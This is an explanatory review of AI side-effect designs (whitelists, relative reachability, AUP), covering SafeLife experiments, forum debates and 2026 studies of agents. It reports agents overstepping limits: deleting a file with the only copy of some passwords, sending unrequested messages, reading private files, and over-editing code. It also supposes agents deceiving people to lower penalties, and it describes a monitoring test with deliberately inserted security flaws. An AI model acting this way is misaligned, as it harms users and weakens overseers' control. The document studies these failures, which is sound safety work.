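Turner tested that claim more directly in the thesis. An AUP agent and an ordinary agent each pursued the original task for ten steps, then switched to an unseen goal. Over 1,000 random goals, the AUP agent scored higher on 78% in the Options world but on only 49% in the Damage world, and Turner could not explain the difference. Its average score in Damage was still slightly higher, because it did much better on a minority of goals. When the new goal was the intended one, which includes avoiding the side effect, the AUP agent led by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. When the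 new goal was the exact opposite, it trailed by only 2 and 20 points. The penalty therefore left the agent better able to achieve the designers' goal in both worlds, but in Damage it gave no advantage on a typical random goal.

### SafeLife

These worlds have dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which every cell is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life. A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies, and all other cells stay as they are. Disturbing a single cell can set off changes that spread across the board.

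The agent walks around the grid and adds or removes living cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked areas or removing unwanted red cells. The reward deliberately leaves out damage to the fragile green patterns nearby, because an explicit penalty would make the test trivial. A separate safety score measures how far cells would have to move to turn the final arrangement of green cells into the one that would have existed without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that measures based on reachability work poorly on boards with random events, where almost every state the agent visits is unique.

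With billions of states, an agent can't learn to pursue a reward that assigns a separate random number to each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* generates a single auxiliary reward in another way:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. A neural network learns to compress each recorded image into one number. That number becomes the auxiliary reward, although nobody has chosen what it stands for.
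3. Over the next million steps, the agent learns how high it could push the number from different situations.
4. It spends the remaining 3.9 million steps learning the task with the AUP penalty, while the weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1. If the weight is too high early on, the agent settles on doing nothing.

The study compared this agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty, and with another that was penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state.

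| Task | AUP: side effects compared with no penalty | AUP: reward compared with no penalty | Penalty on raw change, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher | also few side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects, less reward |
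| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The penalty on raw change protected the green cells well in the first three tasks because little on those boards changes by itself. Any difference from the start was probably caused by the agent, so the penalty comes close to measuring the hidden safety score. In the fourth task, cells change whatever the agent does, and the agent with this penalty moved erratically. It also tended not to move crates that it could have put back later.

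AUP charges little for moving a crate, for a reason that the study proves. If the agent can get from one state to another and back again, and the longer of the two trips takes *k* steps, then the value of any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

*(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)*

With the study's discount factor of 0.97, the total value of a reward can be at most about 33 points. A change that the agent can undo in one step alters that value by at most 1 point, and one that takes ten steps to undo alters it by at most 8.8. An irreversible change can alter it by up to the full 33.

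AUP did badly when the designers made the penalty heavier or used more auxiliary rewards. These are average scores on the first building task, in a separate set of runs:

| Setting | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| One auxiliary reward, final weight 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| Two auxiliary rewards | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| Four auxiliary rewards | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| Eight auxiliary rewards | 1.27 | 0.2 |
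| One auxiliary reward, final weight 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| One auxiliary reward, final weight 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| One auxiliary reward, final weight 5 | 0 | 0 |

Although the loss of reward under heavy penalty weights reflects the familiar trade-off between safety and usefulness, the failure with more auxiliary rewards is more troubling. If AUP works by preserving the ability to pursue many goals, then adding auxiliary rewards should help, as it did in the small grid worlds. But with four auxiliary rewards, the agent lost more than two thirds of its reward and still did nearly as much damage as an agent with no penalty, and the study does not explain why.

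It is also unclear why a single auxiliary reward works so well. The study suggests that one is enough because destroying patterns lowers the value of almost any goal. But the AUP agent also learned the first building task faster than the ordinary agent, and the study raises the possibility that the penalty acts as an extra training signal that happens to guide the agent towards its task. In that case, some of the improvement may have nothing to do with preserving abilities.

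AUP's reduction in side effects also varied with the levels. On the first building task, AUP cut side effects by 72% in the main comparison and 48% in the separate runs, both on the levels used for training. When every episode used a new level, the cut was 22%, and the agent earned 26.1 points compared with 32.1 without a penalty. Compressing the images into 16 numbers instead of one raised the reward to 32.0, with about the same cut in side effects.

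A cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of the pixels, made no difference when the task was to remove red cells. For the task with random new cells, the study contains contradictory statements that this version did extremely poorly and that it cut side effects by 48%.

SafeLife also has levels that would test the agent's foresight by making it walk through either a fragile pattern or one that regrows, but the study did not use them.

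### From objects to abilities

Turner's whitelist rested on the idea that impact is one kind of object becoming another. Writing as TurnTrout, Turner later rejected that idea in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), along with the broader assumption that impact is mainly about how the state of the world changes. The post lists events that an object-based measure gets wrong, such as losing your keys, failing an important exam or going blind. These events matter a great deal to the person affected, but they turn hardly any objects into a different kind.

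Conversely, rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but it would leave nobody better or worse off. TurnTrout concludes that an event has an impact on someone when it changes how well they can get what they want. This requires some physical change, but most physical changes have no such effect.

TurnTrout supports the conclusion by asking what happens when people change their picture of the world. Someone who has no idea what anything is made of would presumably find a $20,000 bonus just as significant as someone who knows about atoms would. But people who learn physics sometimes decide for a while that love cannot exist because there are only particles. TurnTrout remembers being unsure what was a big deal during such a crisis. If our sense of impact followed a fixed description of the world, the crisis should not have affected it. TurnTrout's explanation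 is that people in such a crisis don't know which parts of the new picture they value, so they can't tell whether anything helps or harms them.

These arguments are about human intuition and don't by themselves show that a machine should use the same measure. They do explain why the whitelist missed the wiped disk, since the owner lost the ability to read the data. AUP still needs a good description of the world, because an auxiliary reward can reflect the loss only if it depends on what the disk contains. TurnTrout accepts that the agent's categories must be able to represent whatever people care about.

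Ricardo Meneghin objected in the comments that the stars are a poor example, because no useful agent compares complete physical descriptions of the universe. An agent's internal model leaves out the air it displaces and gives weight to people if they can affect its plans. Meneghin thought that measuring change in that model would therefore give a good impact measure with no extra work. This is a fair defence of state-based measures, since nobody proposes to apply them to particles. But an agent learns to represent what matters to its own task, and side effects often involve things that don't matter to it. A robot that only delivers boxes may not learn to represent the contents of a disk.

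A commenter called riceissa raised what is probably the most serious practical difficulty. An AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to calculate how an action affects what people can achieve, whereas a change of state is easier to compute. And if we could teach an AI human values that well, it's unclear what an impact measure would add. Matthew Barnett replied that maximising a slightly wrong goal might be catastrophic, but using slightly wrong goals to compute a penalty might not be, and that AUP had already worked with auxiliary rewards that did not include the correct one. TurnTrout answered that the post described how people judge impact and had not yet proposed anything to build.

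John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked what exactly an agent should preserve. People's goals concern things in their own picture of the world, and some of those things don't exist. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, for example. An agent that preserves how well people expect to do can succeed by deceiving them, but it's hard to say what preserving how well they actually do would mean for ghosts. TurnTrout agreed and added a worse case. If a person is about to drive off a cliff, realising it would lower their estimate of what they can achieve, so an AI that protects the estimate has a reason to distract them. He conceded that the theory wasn't precise enough to use as an explicit objective.

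Daniel Filan suggested starting from cases where an AI would do something undesirable and looking for what they have in common, instead of analysing what "impact" means. TurnTrout replied that the choice mostly affected exposition, and that discussions of test cases tend to mix up different worries unless people first agree on what they want. The experiments give some support to Filan's approach, because test cases such as the belt and the off switch settled the choice of baseline and the treatment of gains.

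AUP avoids riceissa's difficulty by measuring what the *agent* can achieve, which it can estimate without knowing anything about human values. But what the agent can achieve may differ from what people can achieve, as with the door that only the robot could unlock, and an agent might exploit the difference, for instance by acting through a helper. If the robot copies the disk, keeps the copy to itself and wipes the original, it can restore the data at any time. The full-disk goal is then one step away and its value falls only from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty for wiping the disk drops from 0.25 to 0.025, although the owner has lost everything on it.

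## Which design catches side effects that nobody foresaw

Three of the five changes in the room do harm: the robot can break the vase, wipe the disk or paint the tile. The table gives the penalty for each before the designer applies a penalty weight. The whitelist uses everyday categories, relative reachability has no discounting, and AUP has the same four auxiliary goals as before.

| Harmful change | Effect whitelist | Relative reachability | AUP |
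|---|---|---|---|
| Vase broken | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Disk wiped | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tile painted blue | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The columns use different scales, so 0.8 is not necessarily a heavier penalty than 0.5. The zeros matter more, because a designer can raise any penalty except zero by giving it a larger weight.

The whitelist penalizes changes of category, so it catches the painted tile but misses the wiped disk. Relative reachability and AUP penalize lost options, so they catch the disk. They miss the tile because the robot could repaint it.

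Discounting gives the tile a penalty too small to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, relative reachability penalizes the painted tile by about 0.005. If painting the tile saves the robot two points, the designer needs a penalty weight of about 400 to deter this. At that weight, the robot loses almost 200 points for breaking the vase and would also refuse most tasks that require an irreversible change.

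None of the three designs requires anyone to know in advance that a change is harmful, but the agent has to represent the change. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) distinguishes side effects that an agent cannot observe from those it observes without recognizing the harm, such as a scratch that a robot has made on a wall. All three designs can help only if the robot sees the scratch. The whitelist also needs a separate category for scratched walls. Relative reachability can catch the scratch without that category, as long as the state description includes the scratch and the robot cannot remove it.

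Impact penalties require less foresight about irreversible damage than whitelisting does. The best evidence comes from *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife. AUP reduced damage to green patterns even though the task reward did not account for them and nobody had chosen an auxiliary reward to protect them.

### What the whitelist misses

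The wiped disk is an example of a general weakness, since most of what a software agent alters is information, and an overwritten file still exists as a file. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, avoid the problem by labelling each tool with the consequence of using it. The labels distinguish tools that only compute or read, tools that make correctable changes, and tools that do something irrevocable. They class sending an email as irrevocable because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message.

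However, someone has to think about each tool to label it, and a model may not learn the general rule behind the labels. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small language models to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions. When models had not seen the labels, they associated the habit with particular tool names and lost much of it when given new tools.

A whitelist can also miss slow changes. Turner's program treats small shifts in belief as camera noise, so a vase that crumbles gradually incurs almost no penalty. The designer could compare the robot's present beliefs with its beliefs at the start of the task instead of one step earlier. The penalty for the vase would then be 0.8 however slowly it crumbled. But the robot would also be penalized for flowers that wilted in the meantime, which would give it a reason to interfere with them.

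The agent must also keep track of objects it cannot see. Suppose the robot leaves a vase on the edge of a shelf and the vase falls an hour later. If the robot is watching and its task is still running, the basic whitelist penalizes the breakage when it happens, without having predicted it. Over many trials, a learning agent could connect this penalty with where it put the vase. If the robot has left the room or finished its task, only a version that predicts the fall would penalize it.

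### What the penalties miss

A penalty that compares the agent's action with inaction cannot detect harm that inaction would also cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes. The stepwise inaction baseline therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it too.

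The size of the error depends on how soon the car would crash. Suppose half of all states require clean seats, the agent cannot remove a coffee stain, and the car would leave the road two steps after the agent stopped steering. Under the formula for delayed effects, with *γ* = 0.9 and reachability undiscounted, the penalty for the spill is 0.095. It would be 0.5 in a parked car and zero if the car would crash immediately.

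Krakovna and colleagues suggest redefining inaction as following the road, but they find it hard to come up with such a definition for every task. Returning to the plain inaction baseline would restore the full penalty, because the car would never have left its parking space, but it would also bring back offsetting. The basic whitelist gives "clean seat to stained seat" a penalty of 0.8 whether or not the car is moving. Turner's version with a quota may lose this advantage, since a crash would have spilled the coffee too.

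AUP can also miss the loss of anything that none of its auxiliary rewards depends on. For example, a household robot that built its auxiliary reward from images, as the SafeLife agent did, would not detect that a magnet had erased a disk, because the disk would look the same.

Both penalties miss harm that leaves every option open. *POLAR* (2026) describes a safeguard for language-model agents with the same limitation. People first write down how the effects of each tool can be reversed. Before the agent uses a tool, a program searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, scores the action's reversibility from 0 to 1, and blocks it if there is no acceptable way to undo it. On airline tasks, where a mistaken booking can be hard to reverse, average reward rose for four of the six agents. But the safeguard can let through a harmful action that the agent can undo, and people have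 to describe the tools in each new system before it can work there.

### Test cases that separate the designs

Researchers also compare impact measures on small imagined scenarios. Some of these separate the designs more clearly than the room does.

Both penalties stop the robot from pushing a box permanently into a corner. A whitelist based on categories does not, because the push doesn't change the box's category. A whitelist in a latent space would prevent this only if the space recorded where the box was.

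A robot has already broken one vase, and another stands in its path. It should still take the detour. Suppose the room has these two vases and three features that the robot can change back and forth, again giving 32 states.

| Design | Penalty for the first vase | Penalty for the second vase |
|---|---|---|
| Effect whitelist | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| AUP, average over random auxiliary rewards | 0.03 | 0.05 |

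All three designs pass if the weight is high enough, but relative reachability has the least margin for error on the second vase. If each detour loses the robot two points and the weight is 5, the robot avoids the first vase, because the penalty for breaking it is 2.5 points. If it breaks that vase by accident, it then goes straight through the second, because that penalty is only 1.25 points. With random auxiliary rewards, the penalty is larger for the second vase than for the first, because the best remaining state gets worse more quickly as fewer states are left.

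Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, proposed a case in which an agent has built most of a nuclear power plant. The plant will soon start running, but the agent has not yet added the safety features that would contain the radiation. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for stopping work, because the baseline now includes the radiation. AUP even penalizes adding the safety features, since this changes what the agent can achieve. If relative reachability counts only decreases in reachability, it permits the work but gives the agent no reason to do it.

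With a good enough prediction, the agent would have been penalized earlier, when it made the plant able to run. When the agent discovers the danger only afterwards, the plain inaction baseline works better, because it compares the present with a world in which the plant never existed. A basic whitelist would also penalize the agent when the radiation turned living trees into dead ones, if the agent was still there to see it, but the list would have to include the construction work.

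In one example, an agent has to paint a car pink. The owner will then notice and post about it online, which changes many computers and many people's memories in ways that are hard to reverse. With the plain inaction baseline, the agent can reduce its penalty by tricking the owner into not noticing the new colour. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because, once the car is pink, the baseline includes the owner's reaction. A whitelist with an entry for painting the car gives no incentive for the trick either. It ignores information, which helps here because the post does not turn any object into another kind of object.

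In an example by Armstrong and Levinstein, a robot makes breakfast for Charlie, whose vote will decide an election. If the robot did nothing, Charlie would eat apricots and vote for Alice. Charlie would prefer biscuits, but would vote for Bob after eating them. Impact penalties typically lead the robot to serve apricots. A whitelist that includes baking biscuits does not catch the changed election result, because a different winner is not a new category of object.

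Armstrong and Levinstein think the robot should make the biscuits, because all sorts of minor events could swing an election this close. One could object that an agent allowed to settle every close call could influence many important outcomes. If so, the whitelist misses a large unforeseen effect.

In some other cases, the result depends more on how the agent describes the world than on which design it uses. An agent that cools a data centre will disturb air molecules all over the Earth whether it runs the coolers normally or starts an ice age. Relative reachability can distinguish these two outcomes if a state records average temperatures, but not if it records the position of every molecule. A whitelist likewise needs categories such as fields and glaciers to distinguish them.

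### Is an incomplete whitelist still safe?

Turner claimed that gaps in a whitelist make an agent miss opportunities but do not make it unsafe. This is true of missing entries but not of missing categories. If the designer forgets the entry "closed door to open door", the robot is only discouraged from opening doors. But if the robot has no category for shards, it has to assign the remains of a vase to some other category. If it still classifies them as a vase, it can break vases without penalty.

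*Task Success Is Not Enough* gives evidence that a whitelist can omit acceptable changes. It tests office agents by comparing what they do with a list of permitted changes for each task. The agents can change things only through 18 actions, such as forwarding an email or closing a ticket. The list also names the particular email, event or ticket that the agent may change. Three people judged 106 possible changes without knowing which ones the list permitted. A majority found 6 of the 58 forbidden changes acceptable and none of the 48 permitted changes unacceptable.

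In every clear disagreement, therefore, the list was too strict, as Turner's claim would predict. The evidence is limited because the judges reached no clear majority on 28 of the changes. The test also avoids the problem of missing categories, since its designers built the simulated office and know every action that is possible in it, whereas the designers of a kitchen robot can't be sure they have thought of everything it might do.

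A general whitelist entry can also permit a change to the wrong object. On unambiguous office tasks where the user had authorized some change, 70% of the unauthorized changes affected an object that the user had not authorized the agent to change at all. An entry such as "unanswered email to answered email" would permit a reply to the wrong customer, just as "carrot to slices" permits a robot to slice a neighbour's carrots. Turner's claim therefore holds only if the categories are suitable, the penalty is large enough, and either each listed change is acceptable for every object in its category or the list names individual objects.

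A whitelist still handles unforeseen mistakes better than a list of things that could go wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a grading rubric written before a task often doesn't cover unrequested extras, such as an item an agent adds to a shopping basket. It recommends a separate search for such extras in the full record of the agent's actions. That search can detect the mistake afterwards, but a whitelist gives the agent a reason not to make it.

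### Changes that language-model agents make unasked

No published experiment appears to run an effect whitelist and either penalty in the same environment. Turner compared the whitelist with an ordinary learner, while Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties with one another. Several studies from 2026 measure how often language-model agents do things nobody requested. They test neither design directly, but they show what kinds of change a design would have to catch.

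In the office test, the best of 11 models made an unauthorized change in 5.5% of runs and the worst in 25.9%. Models with similar success rates could differ widely on this measure. Unauthorized changes occurred in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests and 8.4% of the rest. In one task, a customer emailed a complaint about a technical fault, and the user asked the agent to reply. Four of the 11 models also commented on an internal ticket about the fault.

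About half of the runs with unauthorized changes affected something outside the workspace, usually by sending a message. If a sent message counts as irreversible and an internal edit as reversible, relative reachability without discounting would have penalized about half of these runs. This is a rough estimate, because an agent can also delete internal records permanently. A whitelist identical to the test's own list would have penalized all of these runs, but only because that list defines which changes count as unauthorized.

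In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless requests, in about 7,500 runs. The product that asks before continuing exceeded its authority in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three. These rates do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary work, because Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a careless agent would do more damage than a careful one.

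In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two project files, two junk files and a file with the only copy of some passwords for a live system. One agent deleted all five. A whitelist that permits "file to no file" would have allowed this, while one that permits only "temporary file to no file" would have protected the passwords if the agent had classified that file correctly.

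Relative reachability does badly here. Suppose the agent cannot restore deleted files. Deleting the two pieces of rubbish the user wanted gone carries a penalty of 0.75, because it puts three quarters of the folder's 32 possible states out of reach. Deleting the passwords afterwards adds only 0.125, although they matter far more than the rubbish. AUP would do better if one of its auxiliary rewards required the live system to work.

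Qu and colleagues also found that, on matched scenarios, Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of runs without such a statement. They regard the statement as a flaw in a test, because the agent can follow it without working out the limits for itself. For a designer who can supply the statement, the result supports listing permissions, but it doesn't show that the agent would respect limits that nobody had written down.

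An agent can change files without being asked, even when the user has only asked a question. Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who only asked questions, in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. Three models changed files in 6, 15 and 31 of the sessions. A person checked ten of the verdicts and found that three concerned edits to only comments or documents, so not all of these changes altered how a program worked.

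In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) looked for unnecessary changes in 7,660 successful software fixes by 18 models. They reversed one block of changes at a time and reran the task's tests. On a standard set of Python tasks, an average of 11% of the blocks in a fix were not needed to pass the tests. Of the unnecessary blocks they examined further, 89% changed what the program did. Human developers left slightly more unnecessary code by the same measure, but a stricter measure reversed that result.

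A programmer can usually undo an edit, so relative reachability without discounting would not penalize these unnecessary blocks of code. A whitelist would have to specify which edits a fix needs before anyone has written the fix. Even after it is written, separating necessary from unnecessary code automatically is hard. When Goel and colleagues used only tests that the agent could see, they found 67% of the unnecessary code, but more than half of the code they removed was necessary.

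Agents do unrequested things much more often when they meet obstacles. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents simple tasks and simulated ordinary faults such as missing files and unavailable web pages. In 64.85% of 2,000 runs with a fault, the agent did something unsafe that nobody had requested, such as searching private files or contacting strangers. They applied the same method to 406 successful runs without a fault and found almost no such behaviour. Testing an agent only when everything works will therefore miss many of its side effects.

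Some of this behaviour would escape all three designs. When an agent reads a private file, no object changes category. The agent can still reach every state it could before, unless the state description includes what it has learned. AUP would respond only if the information changed how well the agent could pursue one of its auxiliary rewards.

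## Which design leaves room for useful changes that nobody listed

Mending the broken lamp is the only change in the room that people would welcome. A whitelist that contains only "closed door to open door" gives this repair a penalty of 0.8, the same as for breaking the vase. Relative reachability without discounting gives the repair no penalty, and AUP with its four auxiliary goals gives it a penalty of 0.025.

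None of the designs gives the robot a reason to mend the lamp, because the task reward doesn't include it. The penalties matter only if mending would also help with the task. Suppose better light would save the robot two points, the same amount it would save by going straight through the vase. The designer then wants a penalty weight high enough to protect the vase but low enough to allow the repair.

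| Design | Weight at which breaking the vase stops paying | Points the robot then loses by mending the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Effect whitelist | 2.5 | 2 |
| Relative reachability | 4 | 0 |
| AUP | 8 | 0.2 |

Under the whitelist, no weight separates the two changes, so the designer has to add "broken lamp to working lamp" to the list. AUP separates them at any weight between 8 and 80, and relative reachability does so at any weight above 4.

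Relative reachability does well here only because the robot could break the lamp again. If the repair were permanent, the robot would lose access to the 16 states with a broken lamp and incur a penalty of 0.5, the same as for the vase. The measure counts lost states whether or not anybody wants them. AUP's penalty would still be 0.025, but only because a designer chose four goals that don't require a broken lamp. With random auxiliary rewards, AUP would on average penalize the permanent repair and the broken vase equally.

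AUP penalizes the ordinary repair only because Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown.

### When a large reward outbids the list

With a penalty weight of 5, the robot loses four points for any unlisted change that moves a probability by 0.8. It will mend the lamp if better light saves it five points, but it will also break the vase if the shortcut saves five. Under the strict rule of Zhang and colleagues, it would do neither without a person's permission, whatever the reward.

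TurnTrout values the flexibility of a soft whitelist, which lets the agent take a rare opportunity that nobody foresaw. But that flexibility also relies on the task reward, which the designers already suspect is incomplete. A large reward for an unlisted change may mean that the agent has found a good plan, or that it has found a flaw in the reward, as the robot that paints tiles blue has.

A designer can make a soft penalty as firm as a ban by raising the weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives a sufficient weight:

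*weight = largest possible gain over doing nothing / smallest penalty for a harmful action*

If the robot can gain at most 50 points and the smallest penalty for a harmful change is 0.8, the weight has to be 62.5. The robot then also loses 50 points for mending the lamp. If a misreading lowers its probability for "vase" from 0.9 to 0.7, it loses 12.5 points even though the vase is untouched, unless the program corrects for noise. The formula gives no usable weight for the wiped disk, whose penalty is zero, or for a reward without an upper limit.

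A strict rule can work without a list of changes. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* cites a proposal by Bajgar and Horenovsky in which a capable system learns to recognize plans that might violate people's negative rights, such as the right not to be harmed. The system doesn't carry out those plans, and no other goal can override this. The robot could then mend the lamp without asking anyone, since that violates nobody's rights. However, the protection would depend on how well the system recognizes violations.

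### Tiles and traffic lights

A whitelist that covered every harmless change would be very long. If the agent sorts objects into 50 categories, each could turn into any of the other 49, which gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 directed changes. A fifty-first category would add another 100. Reviewing each of the 2,450 for ten seconds would take nearly seven hours, much of it spent on changes that never happen, such as "curtain to carrot".

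Turner proposed learning the whitelist from demonstrations, but these contain only the changes that somebody happened to make. Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments on Turner's post that allowing an agent to paint any tile would require a separate entry for each change of colour, such as red to blue, blue to red and red to yellow. Ten colours would require 90 entries, and the demonstrations would not include them all.

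The obvious remedy is a learner that sees a few tiles change colour and infers that any tile is allowed to become any colour. Shah asked what such a learner would do in an agent that controls traffic lights. After seeing lights change from red to green, it might infer that they are also allowed to change from green to red. The two inferences have the same form, because in each case only an object's colour changes. A person knows that the first is harmless and the second can cause a crash because they know what tiles and traffic lights are for.

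Filling in the list by chaining has the same problem. Suppose the demonstrations show a light going from green to amber, amber to red and red to green. If the program permits every change that can be made by chaining listed changes, these three entries permit all six changes among the three colours, including green straight to red. But with ten tile colours, a loop of ten demonstrations would permit all 90 repaintings, which is what the designer wanted.

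Turner replied that the designer might have to accept the lost paintwork. Because of the traffic-light problem, he didn't see how to expect sensible generalization here, but he was unsure how much this would matter in practice.

This is a reasonable default, since an unpainted tile is a much smaller loss than a crash. A designer could also generalize by hand, with a single rule that any tile may become any colour. That takes one decision instead of 90 and does not affect traffic lights. But in the room with five changes, the rule would let the robot spray the red tile blue, the trick the whitelist had prevented. Whether painting a tile is useful or harmful depends on the task, so no general entry about tiles can be right in both cases.

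### Filling the gaps

Learned latent spaces and demonstrations don't resolve the dilemma, although Shah thought that together they might make whitelisting practical on a large scale. In a latent space, a change close to a listed one incurs a smaller penalty. Imagine a space with colour on one axis (red at 0, green at 1) and kind of object on the other (tiles at 0, traffic lights at 3). The list contains "red tile to green tile" and "red light to green light". By the formula given earlier, painting a green tile red incurs a penalty of 2, and so does switching a green light to red. Any rescaling of the penalty changes both equally.

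A space with tile colours close together and traffic-light colours far apart would separate the two cases. But the network that produces the space would first have to learn that colour matters more on a traffic light than on a tile.

Turner's other repair was to have the agent ask a person about any unlisted change that many rewarding plans depend on. This uses people's time well, because most of the 2,450 changes would never come up. But if mending the lamp would help only the people in the room, none of the robot's plans depend on it, so the robot never asks. A flaw in the reward can also make many rewarding plans depend on a change that should stay forbidden. The robot could ask first about "red tile to blue tile", and the person answering would have to notice that allowing it would defeat the purpose of the task.

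The agent also has to learn when to ask. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small language models on examples of what not to do, then tested them on new requests where it was unclear which contact the user meant. None of the models learned to ask. Earlier work they cite suggests models need positive examples of asking for clarification.

### Learning which effects people mind

People can also tell the agent which effects are bad instead of listing those that are acceptable. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug because its model of the room does not say that rugs matter. The agent learns a penalty for such effects in three steps:

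1. It collects feedback on particular actions in particular states.
2. It trains a random forest, a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees, to estimate the penalty in situations that the feedback did not cover.
3. It plans again, taking the estimated penalties into account.

The designer sets a slack instead of a penalty weight, which is the amount of task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. The smallest slack that avoids them entirely is the best score overall minus the best score without any harmful action. The robot that loses two points by going round the vase needs a slack of 2. A slack is easier to interpret than a weight because it is in the same units as the task reward. But the agent will give up all the reward the slack allows, even for a tiny reduction in side effects. If every route does some harm, the calculation gives no finite answer,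 so the user has to choose a number.

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on two small simulated problems. In one, a robot pushed a box over different floor surfaces. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles.

- **Corrections.** A person watches the agent, stops it when it does something unacceptable and names a better action. This needed few samples but constant supervision.
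- **Approval.** The agent asks about randomly chosen actions. When the person rejected every harmful action, 500 questions greatly reduced side effects. When the person rejected only the severe ones, the agent did not learn about the mild ones.
- **Demonstrations.** The agent assumes that its own plan is harmful wherever it differs from what the person did. Even a large number of demonstrations did not always work, because they gave no information about states the person never visited.

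This method generalizes better than a list of separate entries. Once the agent has learned that pushing a box over one patch of rug is bad, it can predict the same for every other patch. But it can generalize only over the features in its description of the world. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor surface from the robot's description, feedback about rugs and bare floor appeared to conflict, and the robot became worse at avoiding side effects. Similarly, a learner that records only an object's colour before and after a change would confuse a tile changing colour with a traffic light doing so.

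Such an agent can mend the lamp straight away because it treats an effect as acceptable until feedback suggests otherwise. It can also break the first vase, because it lacks the whitelist's safe default for effects that nobody has judged yet. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, and that appear immediately after the action. Within those limits, it leaves more room than a whitelist does for useful changes that nobody listed.

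They also object that relative reachability may penalize welcome effects because it doesn't account for people's preferences. The permanently mended lamp supports this objection.

### A cure for a disease

Some useful changes have enormous effects, such as curing a fatal disease, which alters how long people live, what they do and how many of them there are. Krakovna doubted that a whitelist could cover all these consequences. Turner answered that curing people would presumably be on the list, or that the agent could ask to add it. Turner thought the remaining difficulty was that the cured people would go on to break things, and a badly designed agent would count those breakages against the cure. Otherwise, the single entry "sick person to healthy person" lets the agent cure any number of people without a penalty.

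Impact penalties have no list of allowed effects to add an entry to. Suppose a hospital room has 32 possible states, and the patient is alive in half of them. If the agent does nothing, the patient will die, leaving 16 states reachable. If the agent cures the patient, all 32 remain reachable, including those in which the patient is dead, because the patient will still die one day. If the patient is instead healthy and the agent poisons them, the number of reachable states falls from 32 to 16.

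| Action | Penalty if only decreases count | Penalty if all differences count |
|---|---|---|
| Curing the dying patient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Poisoning the healthy patient | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the penalty counts all differences, the designer cannot permit the cure and prevent a poisoning by adjusting the penalty's weight. Suppose the cure earns ten points. The agent will carry it out only if the weight is below 20, and at any such weight it would also poison a patient if doing so earned ten points.

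Counting only decreases solves this when the agent cures a single patient, but not when it permanently eradicates the disease. The agent would then lose access to every state in which the disease exists, just as it loses access to states with a broken lamp after a permanent repair. If half of all states include the disease, the penalty is again 0.5.

The upper limit on relative reachability makes this problem worse. The penalty can never exceed 1, because an agent cannot lose access to more than all of its states. At a weight of 4, which is just enough to protect the vase, the agent loses at most four points. It would cure the disease for ten points, but it would also cause any disaster that earned it more than four. To deter a disaster worth 50 points, the designer needs a weight of at least 50. The agent would then lose 25 points for any irreversible step that halved the number of reachable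 states, which could include breaking the eggs for an omelette.

The right weight also changes with the circumstances. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tested a fixed AUP weight in a simulated field, where an agent had to reach a goal without harming wildlife that was plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. An otherwise identical agent raised its weight after doing harm and lowered it after safe steps. In summer, the fixed-weight agent did more harm (a score of 88 versus 61). In winter it did less (19 versus 55), but it stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 squares, compared with 36 for the other agent.

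Adjusting the weight of the impact penalty still involves a tradeoff between limiting harm and keeping the agent useful. In a test on 300 software bugs, a coding agent offered three fixes for each bug. About half the time, the most thorough fix contained a security flaw that the testers had told the agent to insert. Weaker models scored the fixes, and the penalty for each fix depended on how far its scores differed from those of the least thorough one.

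| Setting | Accepted fixes with an inserted flaw | Faults solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the least thorough fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
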